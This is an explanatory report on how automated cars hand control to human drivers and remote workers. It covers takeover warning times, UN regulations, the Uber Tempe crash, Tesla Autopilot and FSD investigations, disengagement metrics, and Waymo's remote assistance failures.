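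If this is right, a camera that checks whether the user is alert mostly indicates how soon they will press the button, and is a less reliable guide to whether they will cope with the traffic. A weakness in the evidence for spare capacity is that drivers rated themselves after each takeover, so those who had just had a fright may have given themselves lower ratings.

The experiment was also easier for drivers than real driving would be. Each takeover demand came within a minute of the start, so nobody had time to doze off or become engrossed in anything. The researchers excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers because participants had taken control too early or forgotten to press the button. That is reasonable when studying how a normal takeover works, but a safety threshold has to allow for drivers who forget the button.

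### What a ten-second warning means for slow drivers

Liang and colleagues report in their review that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. A warning as long as the median takeover time is, by definition, too short for half of drivers. A warning as long as the mean is enough for slightly more drivers, because the slow responders pull the mean above the median, but it is still too short for a large share of them.

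A 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues gives figures to work with. Older drivers who had been reading took over after 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data. The logarithm of the takeover time then has a standard deviation σ and a mean μ given by

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166

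μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.38

The median takeover time is e^μ, or about 4.0 seconds. The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is the area under the standard normal curve to the right of (ln *t* − μ)/σ.

After the first input, the driver still has to steer around the hazard or slow down. Another experiment in the review tested how much time drivers need between that input and the hazard, and 4 seconds was the shortest interval that kept collisions below the researchers' preset limit. The table applies both figures to a hazard that the car will reach when the warning runs out.

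| Warning | Drivers who have made no deliberate input when it runs out | Drivers with less than 4 seconds left after their first input, or none |
|---|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the mean) | 42% | nearly all |
| 7 seconds | 8% | 76% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% | 16% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | 0.6% |

These percentages depend on the assumed distribution, especially in the last row, and they treat takeover times as fixed, although people tend to slow down when they have more time. Still, the gap between the columns is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. With ten seconds of warning, nearly everyone in this group does something in time, but about one in six may not have long enough to do it well. Even the 1.2% would amount to 12,000 in a million handovers. Real users could include some who are asleep or wearing headphones, so very slow takeovers may well be more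 common than in a simulator.

But a longer warning isn't always better. Huang and Pitts found that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it. Researchers in another experiment tested warnings of up to 60 seconds and concluded that 10 seconds was acceptable, although older participants in a third study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The right length also seems to depend on speed. In one study, seven seconds was judged too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

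Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long its current user will need to take over and add a buffer. That time is hard to predict. The most accurate model in their simulator study was still wrong by 0.88 seconds on average, and it used questionnaire answers that drivers gave after the takeover, which a car would not have beforehand. An adaptive warning would still need a generous buffer, especially for users the car knows little about.

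### Will this person do better than the car?

Even a well-timed handover is only worthwhile if this particular person, after the delay, will do better than the car can do now. Suppose that the automated part of the trip has to end. The car can ask the user and stop only if nobody responds, or it can begin to stop at once. Call the harm from stopping *S*, the harm from driving on during the wait *D*, and the harm from a bungled takeover *B*. If the user fails to respond with probability *r* and bungles the takeover with probability *b*, asking is the better choice when

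*D* + *rS* + *bB* < *S*

On the earlier invented scale of harm, a justified stop scores 5 on a hard shoulder and 25 in a motorway lane. Suppose a bungled takeover scores 100, the ten-second wait scores 0.2, and 5% of users do not respond. Asking the user to take over is then better than stopping only if users bungle fewer than about 4.6% of takeovers when a hard shoulder is available, or about 24% when the car would have to stop in its lane.

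The wait also matters, because if the brakes are getting weaker and ten more seconds of driving score 5, stopping on the shoulder is better than asking even a perfect driver to take over. Regulation 157's exception for severe failures roughly covers this case. In all other cases, the car must wait the ten seconds, even if the hard shoulder is empty and the user looks confused. A fixed rule is easier to test than a judgement about each user, and it keeps manufacturers from stopping cars on motorways whenever they have a doubt, but it will sometimes require the worse option.

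A handover is most likely to make things worse just before a collision. A user who looks up and sees a lorry close ahead may steer sharply towards the next lane while the car is already braking successfully. The regulation allows the car to delay giving up control until the danger has passed, and to reduce or ignore the user's input if it predicts that the input would cause an imminent collision. The user can nominally take over at any time, but the car can override them for a second or two.

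The newer and much broader UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, separates driving features that depend on a "fallback user" from those that do not, as a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs explains. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines this person as someone able to intervene within a time that suits the activities they are allowed to do. On that definition, a car that permits films has to give more warning than one that permits only conversation. (In Britain, the fallback user would be the "user-in-charge", whom the law would largely protect from prosecution for how the car drives.)

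Under Regulation 185, the handover is a deactivation procedure that requires the user to be "suitably engaged". Summaries of proposed changes on GlobalAutoRegs indicate that the test includes touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed to tighten these provisions. If the user is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to abandon the handover and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It would also have to suspend any entertainment it provides as soon as the procedure begins, and intensify its warnings if the user is slow to respond. Regulation 157 already has versions of all three requirements, which suggests that some of the older detail did not carry over to the broader regulation.

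Other parts of the package go further than Regulation 157. The car would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could take it back if the user is not controlling the car safely. It could also tell the user to get ready without starting the handover, which might give slow responders more time without an alarm that seems premature. If there is too little time for a handover, the car would stop instead. Instead of requiring contact with the steering wheel, the proposals would require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. That would test what the user does as well as where they are looking, although someone would still have to define an appropriate response.

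## Can a supervising driver catch errors the car does not report?

Every handover described so far begins with a signal from the car. But a Level 2 car, which its driver must supervise, can make a mistake without giving one, because software cannot warn of an error it has not detected. The same is true of prototype driverless cars, which companies test on public roads with a trained operator in the driving seat. The driver or operator then has to notice the mistake unprompted and correct it in time.

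### Why supervision gets harder as the system improves

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The account also reviews decades of research on people who monitor automation. People who oversee a system that rarely fails tend to stop checking it closely, which is called automation complacency. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are more likely to miss a failure in a more reliable system, because complacency gets worse as failures become rarer.

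Drivers who pay less attention as the software improves can cancel out the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 2% of them. That leaves one uncorrected error every 50,000 miles. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and misses 20%, the result is the same. The risk falls only if the error rate drops by a larger factor than the driver's miss rate rises.

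The NTSB found that the Uber operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads before the crash looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She had three weeks of training, had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and had received an award for her performance.

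She was also streaming a television show, so this was partly a choice and not just fading attention. One person's eye movements can't show how supervisors behave in general, but other operators also used their phones. Uber rarely checked its cabin videos, yet in the eleven months to February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone ban.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The table combines the software's records with the video of the operator.

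| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove normally | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar, about 107 metres ahead, and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown"; predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
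| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, first a stationary one and then one travelling along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as unknown and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
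| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Had not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |
| 0 | | Hit the woman at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles would follow their lane. It also could not predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk unless it first classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

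The second failure was between recognising the emergency and acting on it. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber's engineers added this delay, mentioned earlier, to guard against false alarms. If the hazard was still there after one second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

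Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because there was also a limit on how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit, a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds would still have been going roughly 35 mph when it reached her. Uber later removed the delay, let the car brake to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash, and quadrupled the build-up limit. With these changes, the same rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

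### A backup driver without an alert

Uber's design depended on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the car gave her no alert when the one-second delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. So she could respond to an alert, even on a trip when she was often watching her phone. But if she had again taken 3 seconds, an alert at the start of the delay would still have come too late. To be useful, an alert would have had to come earlier, while the software still predicted that the pedestrian would stay outside the car's path.

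An attentive driver would probably have done better. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and start responding. The lower figure allows for the curve the car was leaving, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The road had street lighting, and a police officer who later drove the same car slowly towards the site could see a person in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres).

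Uber had removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. That ranking seems a little generous to Uber. Uber knew its software was unreliable enough to need a one-second check before braking, and it relied on one unsupervised operator to respond during that second.

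### How gaze and steering torque become warnings

A driver-monitoring system is meant to keep the supervising driver alert. One type uses a camera to estimate where the driver is looking and warns the driver after they look away from the road for longer than a set time. If the driver does not respond, the car can intensify the warning or end the assistance. Another type measures the torque, or twisting force, that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel and warns the driver if it stays too low for too long. A lockout temporarily prevents a driver who repeatedly ignores warnings from using the assistance.

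After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The operator in Tempe last looked down 6 seconds before impact, so if her car had had this system with a 3-second threshold, the alert would have sounded with 3 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to be sure of stopping in time. The operator would therefore have had about one second to look up, see the woman and brake.

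The alert might therefore not have prevented the crash at the last moment. But in the three minutes before the crash, seven of the driver's 23 looks down lasted at least 3 seconds. The alert would have gone off repeatedly well before the car got near the woman, and a supervisor could have ended the trip. Gaze monitoring is probably more useful for correcting a habit of looking down than for preventing a crash in the final seconds.

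Torque is a weaker sign of attention, because a hand can rest on the wheel while the driver reads a phone, but it can also be a sign that the driver wants to take over. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, using a simulator and 24 drivers aged 23 to 36. "Meaningful human control" is the idea that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people involved, and that responsibility for its actions should be traceable to at least one person.

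The simulated car drove at a constant 50 km/h along a country road and overtook slower vehicles. In every automated trial it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. Drivers had no pedals, so they could avoid the collision only by steering. In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave up control when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, roughly what a 100-gram weight hanging from the side of the wheel would produce. It started taking back control once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

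Drivers felt that the car understood them less the more they and the automation pulled against each other. They also reported feeling less in control when the wheel resisted them, and more in control when it gently guided them the way they wanted to go. So a driver who notices an error may still have to struggle with the system to correct it.

The study does not test vigilance, because the researchers warned drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and the automation then failed eight times in about 14 minutes. Real supervisors may wait months for a failure. George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating control, because they tested only a small group of drivers with similar backgrounds.

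### Tesla's recall and what it changed

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines lane steering with adaptive cruise control. NHTSA spent years investigating whether the system kept drivers attentive. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the agency looked at 956 crashes but set aside more than half, for reasons such as too little data, Autopilot not being on or someone else being at fault.

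NHTSA and Tesla began talks in October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. The recall covered every model equipped with any version of Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Tesla conceded in its filing, which NHTSA later quoted, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and its remedy was a software update. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

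The agency immediately opened a recall query on the update, with four main concerns:

- At least 20 crashes had involved cars with the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).
- In NHTSA's own tests with the camera obscured, the agency could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
- Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Fortune (2024) gives the example of a more noticeable slowdown when Autopilot disengages, which was off unless the driver turned it on.
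- Drivers could choose to activate Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, but this was not the default setting on cars that received the update in the field, as IoT World Today reported.

The 20 crashes alone do not show that the remedy failed, because that would require comparing them with the miles driven and the crash rate before the update. The camera test is stronger evidence, though only about what happens when the camera is obscured. The opt-in settings are harder to defend, since a driver who wants to watch a film is unlikely to switch on a feature meant to prevent that. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune that he found it hard to believe much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety.

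NHTSA also asked Tesla how often cars had issued hands-on-wheel warnings and how many drivers Tesla had locked out. Tesla locks drivers out after three or five "forced disengagements" for inattention. These counts would be useful but ambiguous, because a fall in warnings after an update could mean either that drivers are paying more attention or that the monitor is missing more of their lapses.

### Full Self-Driving when the cameras cannot see

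Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is also Level 2, despite the name. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust and mist.

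In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the collision. In some crashes, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

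A supervising driver cannot easily make up for this failure, because glare and fog also make it harder for people to see. The driver has to realise both that there is a hazard and that the car may not be able to perceive it. NHTSA's evidence does not establish how often this happens. The agency has no figure for how many drives in glare ended safely, and it believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

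In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. It was one of three investigations into FSD at the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Another investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that the investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and had reached 62 complaints by December 2025. Many drivers who crashed said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla responds that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. That fairly describes the driver's role at Level 2, but the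 instruction does not make people better at watching for rare errors.

NHTSA appears not to have ordered or obtained a recall in the visibility case by mid-November 2026. That month, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on newly identified cases from federal filings. That one of the systems was on does not show that it caused the crash, and redactions in the filings make this harder for outsiders to judge. (Tesla says FSD is far safer than human drivers, a claim that Senator Markey's office (2026) called weakly supported and misleading.)

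### Why miles per disengagement is a weak measure

If supervisors catch errors, how seldom they intervene may seem a good measure of the system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles made this measure well known by requiring companies that tested automated cars to report their disengagements every year. People then ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Suppose the software makes *e* dangerous errors per mile, the driver catches a share *q* of them, and the driver also takes over *u* times per mile when nothing dangerous would have happened. Leaving aside disengagements that the system starts itself,

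miles per disengagement = 1 / (*eq* + *u*)

Only *e* describes how safe the software is. Suppose two drivers supervise identical software that makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles (these numbers are again invented). A cautious driver catches every error and also takes over needlessly nine times every 1,000 miles, which gives 100 miles per disengagement. An inattentive driver catches half of the errors and never takes over needlessly, which gives 2,000 miles per disengagement. The second result looks twenty times better, but that driver misses one dangerous error every 2,000 miles.

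The route also changes the result, since *e* is lower on a quiet, dry road than in a city centre at night. A company can therefore improve its figure by choosing easier roads. It can also tell its operators to wait longer before they intervene, and operators who know that the figure matters may do so without being told. Waiting to see whether the car will correct itself is dangerous because it leaves less time to prevent a crash.

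Uber asked its operators to mark each takeover as either "Critical", for a potential hazard, or "Autonomy", for odd but harmless behaviour. These labels help, but they depend on an operator's quick judgement of what would have happened next. A raw count of disengagements conveys little because it weights them all equally. The Tempe trip included two: an announced one about 19 minutes before the crash, which the operator handled without trouble, and one when she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

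Small samples also make takeover rates uncertain. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested route-planning software on more than 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas for Motional, a driverless-car company. Even if a car completed 500 miles without a takeover, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one every 170 miles. The researchers instead compare planners on several measures, including safety, progress and comfort, in simulation and on the road.

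### Simulating what the driver prevented

The usual correction is counterfactual simulation, in which engineers take the recording from just before a takeover, remove the driver's action, and let the software continue in a simulated version of the scene. They classify the takeover as necessary if the simulated car crashes, and as merely cautious if it slows down and continues safely. Counting only the necessary takeovers removes much of *u* from the formula.

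The simulation also has to continue the rest of the scene, which is difficult. If the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, one may drive into the back of the simulated car because it cannot react to the change. If they do react, the simulation needs a model of how. Tomov and colleagues describe both problems in training driving software. Software trained among recorded vehicles that never react can become overcautious about being hit from behind, while software trained among simple reactive vehicles can learn to ignore this risk entirely. Tomov and colleagues add that building realistic simulated road users can be as hard as building the planner.

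Two simulations examined what a different system would have done in the Tempe crash. In one, Volvo tested the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to move out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. When Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a moving dummy, the car also either avoided it or slowed down considerably.

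Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber had already changed the software in response to this crash, the rerun is a much better test of whether Uber fixed the known fault than of how the car would handle an unfamiliar one.

Simulation also cannot restore the *q* in the formula, because it starts from the moments when a driver intervened. If the driver misses an error and luck prevents a crash, there is no takeover to replay. To find those errors, someone must search the whole recording for near misses, including the hours when the driver did not intervene.

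## When does a driverless car ask a remote worker for help?

A robotaxi with no driver aboard to catch its mistakes usually gets human help only by requesting it. In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how this works: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares Aurora's remote workers to dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. The seven replies describe remote assistance in detail, but the companies wrote them under political pressure and outsiders have checked few of the claims.

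### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where oddly placed cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car may ask a remote worker which lane is closed. The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

The worker can answer by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, proposing a path. The ADS checks the answer against its current sensor data and decides whether to act on it. The worker then returns to a pool to wait for a question from another car. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds".

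While the car waits for an answer, it keeps working on the problem and keeps driving if it can do so safely. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a worker answers. It also says that they sometimes request help as an extra check when they could confidently proceed without it, so a request doesn't always mean that the car is stuck.

Other companies' cars ask at different points. Motional's cars typically stop first, then send a proposed plan that the worker can approve or replace. May Mobility's workers approve manoeuvres that the company has not cleared in advance. In a Tesla robotaxi, the passenger can also ask for help. The reasons for asking change as the software improves. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% now.

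If the link to the remote worker fails, Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if no worker responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's workers do not watch cars continuously or look for moments to step in, so they will not catch an error that the car has not detected. Kröger and Brettin worked through several kinds of failure with a small group of experts and found cases in which the car would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. They therefore ask whether someone outside the car should monitor it all the time.

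### When the worker drives

Tesla lets remote workers drive the car as well as give it advice. Its letter describes remote driving as a last resort for when a car is in a bad position. A worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits the worker to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets it move the car without waiting for an emergency crew or one of its own staff.

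Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained worker make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. The tool is meant to get the car out of a high-speed lane and fully onto the shoulder. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

Speed limits matter here because of latency, the delay before a picture or command reaches the other end of the link. If the video arrives 300 milliseconds late, a car doing 10 mph is 1.3 metres ahead of where the worker sees it. At 40 mph it is 5.4 metres ahead, and a command to brake still has to travel back. With remote assistance, the ADS does the braking, so the same delay is much less dangerous.

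### What the companies told Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) combines the letters with the companies' answers to follow-up questions. The table shows the latencies the companies gave.

| Company | Stated one-way latency | Where its remote workers are |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None given | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
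| Motional | 300 ms from car to worker, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | None given | Texas and California |
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for those abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance, so each company chooses its own. The lack of a standard is a problem, but network latency may be the wrong thing to limit. The connection to Waymo's overseas centres is a tenth of a second slower than to its American ones, while a worker needs seconds to study a scene and answer. A limit on how old the worker's information can be when the car acts on the answer would cover both delays.

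All seven companies declined to say how often their workers intervene. Waymo and Tesla called such figures trade secrets, and Waymo added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software because the car resolves most of them itself. May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way to count. Nuro said that disclosing details could create security and privacy problems. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

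The argument about comparability has some merit. Like miles per disengagement, a request rate makes a cautious system look worse, because a car that asks for help when it is only slightly uncertain will ask more often than a reckless one. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which is more informative, and companies could report how long cars wait for an answer. Trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding the figures from a regulator, which could receive them in confidence. When the report came out in March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate and was working on legislation covering latency, the workers' location and qualifications, and reporting.

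### Can the car reject bad advice?

The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo cited a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Zoox said its robotaxis would not act on guidance based on outdated images if that guidance conflicted with reality or created a safety risk.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which this protection failed. On 12 January 2026, about a month after Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall over school buses, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a bus on the other side of the road that was picking up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and asked a remote worker, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No",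 and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Markey's office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. It asks about the licence because about half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and need only a Philippine one, but this worker was in Michigan. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them too. Simple human error seems more likely than either explanation.

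The car's ability to reject advice offers little protection against such an error. If a worker proposes a path through a cyclist, the car's own sensors can show that the path is unsafe. In Austin, the car asked about a fact it could not determine itself, and the wrong answer removed its reason for waiting. The road ahead was presumably clear, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong. The companies' claim may well hold for physical obstacles, but it is much weaker for traffic rules.

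The software could treat the answer as evidence, not as a final decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 90% sure that the bus has its signals on and that workers answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

If passing an active school bus has a harm score of 100 and a needless wait has a score of 1, the car should wait whenever the probability that the bus is active is above about 1%. It should therefore stay where it is and ask a second worker. The NTSB's account does not include how sure the car was. Second opinions do take up more of the workers' time.

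### How many workers are enough?

Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker, although not every car is on the road at once. Without knowing how often the cars request help, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 workers are more than enough or barely enough.

In an invented example, 3,000 cars each make one request an hour and each request takes one minute on average, which is exactly enough work to keep 50 people busy. With only 50 workers, a queue would soon build up, because requests arrive at random and workers can't use idle time from a quiet spell to answer requests in a busy one. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary, gives an average wait of 50 seconds with 51 workers and about 5 seconds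 with 55. With 70 workers, about one request in 200 has to wait.

If the number of requests triples, the company needs 150 workers just to keep up. With 70 workers, the queue grows until the cars not waiting make only as many requests as the workers can handle. If waiting cars stand still, just over half the fleet is then stationary at any moment, and each request takes about 23 minutes.

The surge can be limited to one city. Suppose 1,000 cars there start asking for help every ten minutes while the other 2,000 carry on as before. The fleet now makes 8,000 requests an hour, enough work for 133 people. If all cars share one pool of workers, cars in other cities wait longer too.

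Staffing therefore limits how many cars can be uncertain at once before those waiting for help block the road. A company can raise this limit by hiring more workers, or by programming its cars to ask less often and make more decisions themselves. It can also press workers to answer faster, at the risk of more mistakes. Waymo measures both whether its workers answer correctly and how long they take.

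### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. Waymo says that in this outage its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

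At first the cars coped fairly well. As the outage continued into the evening, the requests overloaded the system, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026, The Voice of San Francisco reported. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car may have stopped several times, although some accounts describe the stoppages as separate cars. If most of the stoppages were at dark signals, the cars stopped roughly once for every four or five signals they crossed successfully.

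The city also had trouble reaching the company. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

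Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least three. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve a car.

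The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems broadly right, although the cars' rule for when to ask was part of the problem. It is sensible for one car to ask for confirmation at a dark junction, and this becomes a problem only when hundreds of cars do it at once. A staffing plan based on ordinary days won't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that requests are independent, when a shared cause can trigger them together.

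Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests for help. The company also says it can add workers when demand rises, but at the hearing its representatives could not say how many it had added for surges and declined to disclose how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

### Who may restart a stopped car?

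Kröger and Brettin report that under EU rules a car's self-checks can be enough for it to leave a minimal risk condition, but the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the car resumes. Swiss rules allow only a driver on the spot to move a car that cannot leave by itself, whereas in Germany a remote supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes. They found no detailed procedure for the restart in European, German, Swiss or American requirements, and nothing in the EU rules on how to remove a car whose fault persists.

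Some of Waymo's robotaxis resume by themselves after a stop, while others need help, which may come from a remote worker, a roadside crew or a police officer. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo car stopped near the shooting in Austin, a police officer climbed in and, with the company's help, took nearly a minute to disengage the system and drive to a car park.

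Waymo allows only its US-based Event Response Team to move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). But the wrong answer about the school bus also caused a stopped car to move. A rule about who may restart a car therefore has to cover workers who only answer questions from the car.

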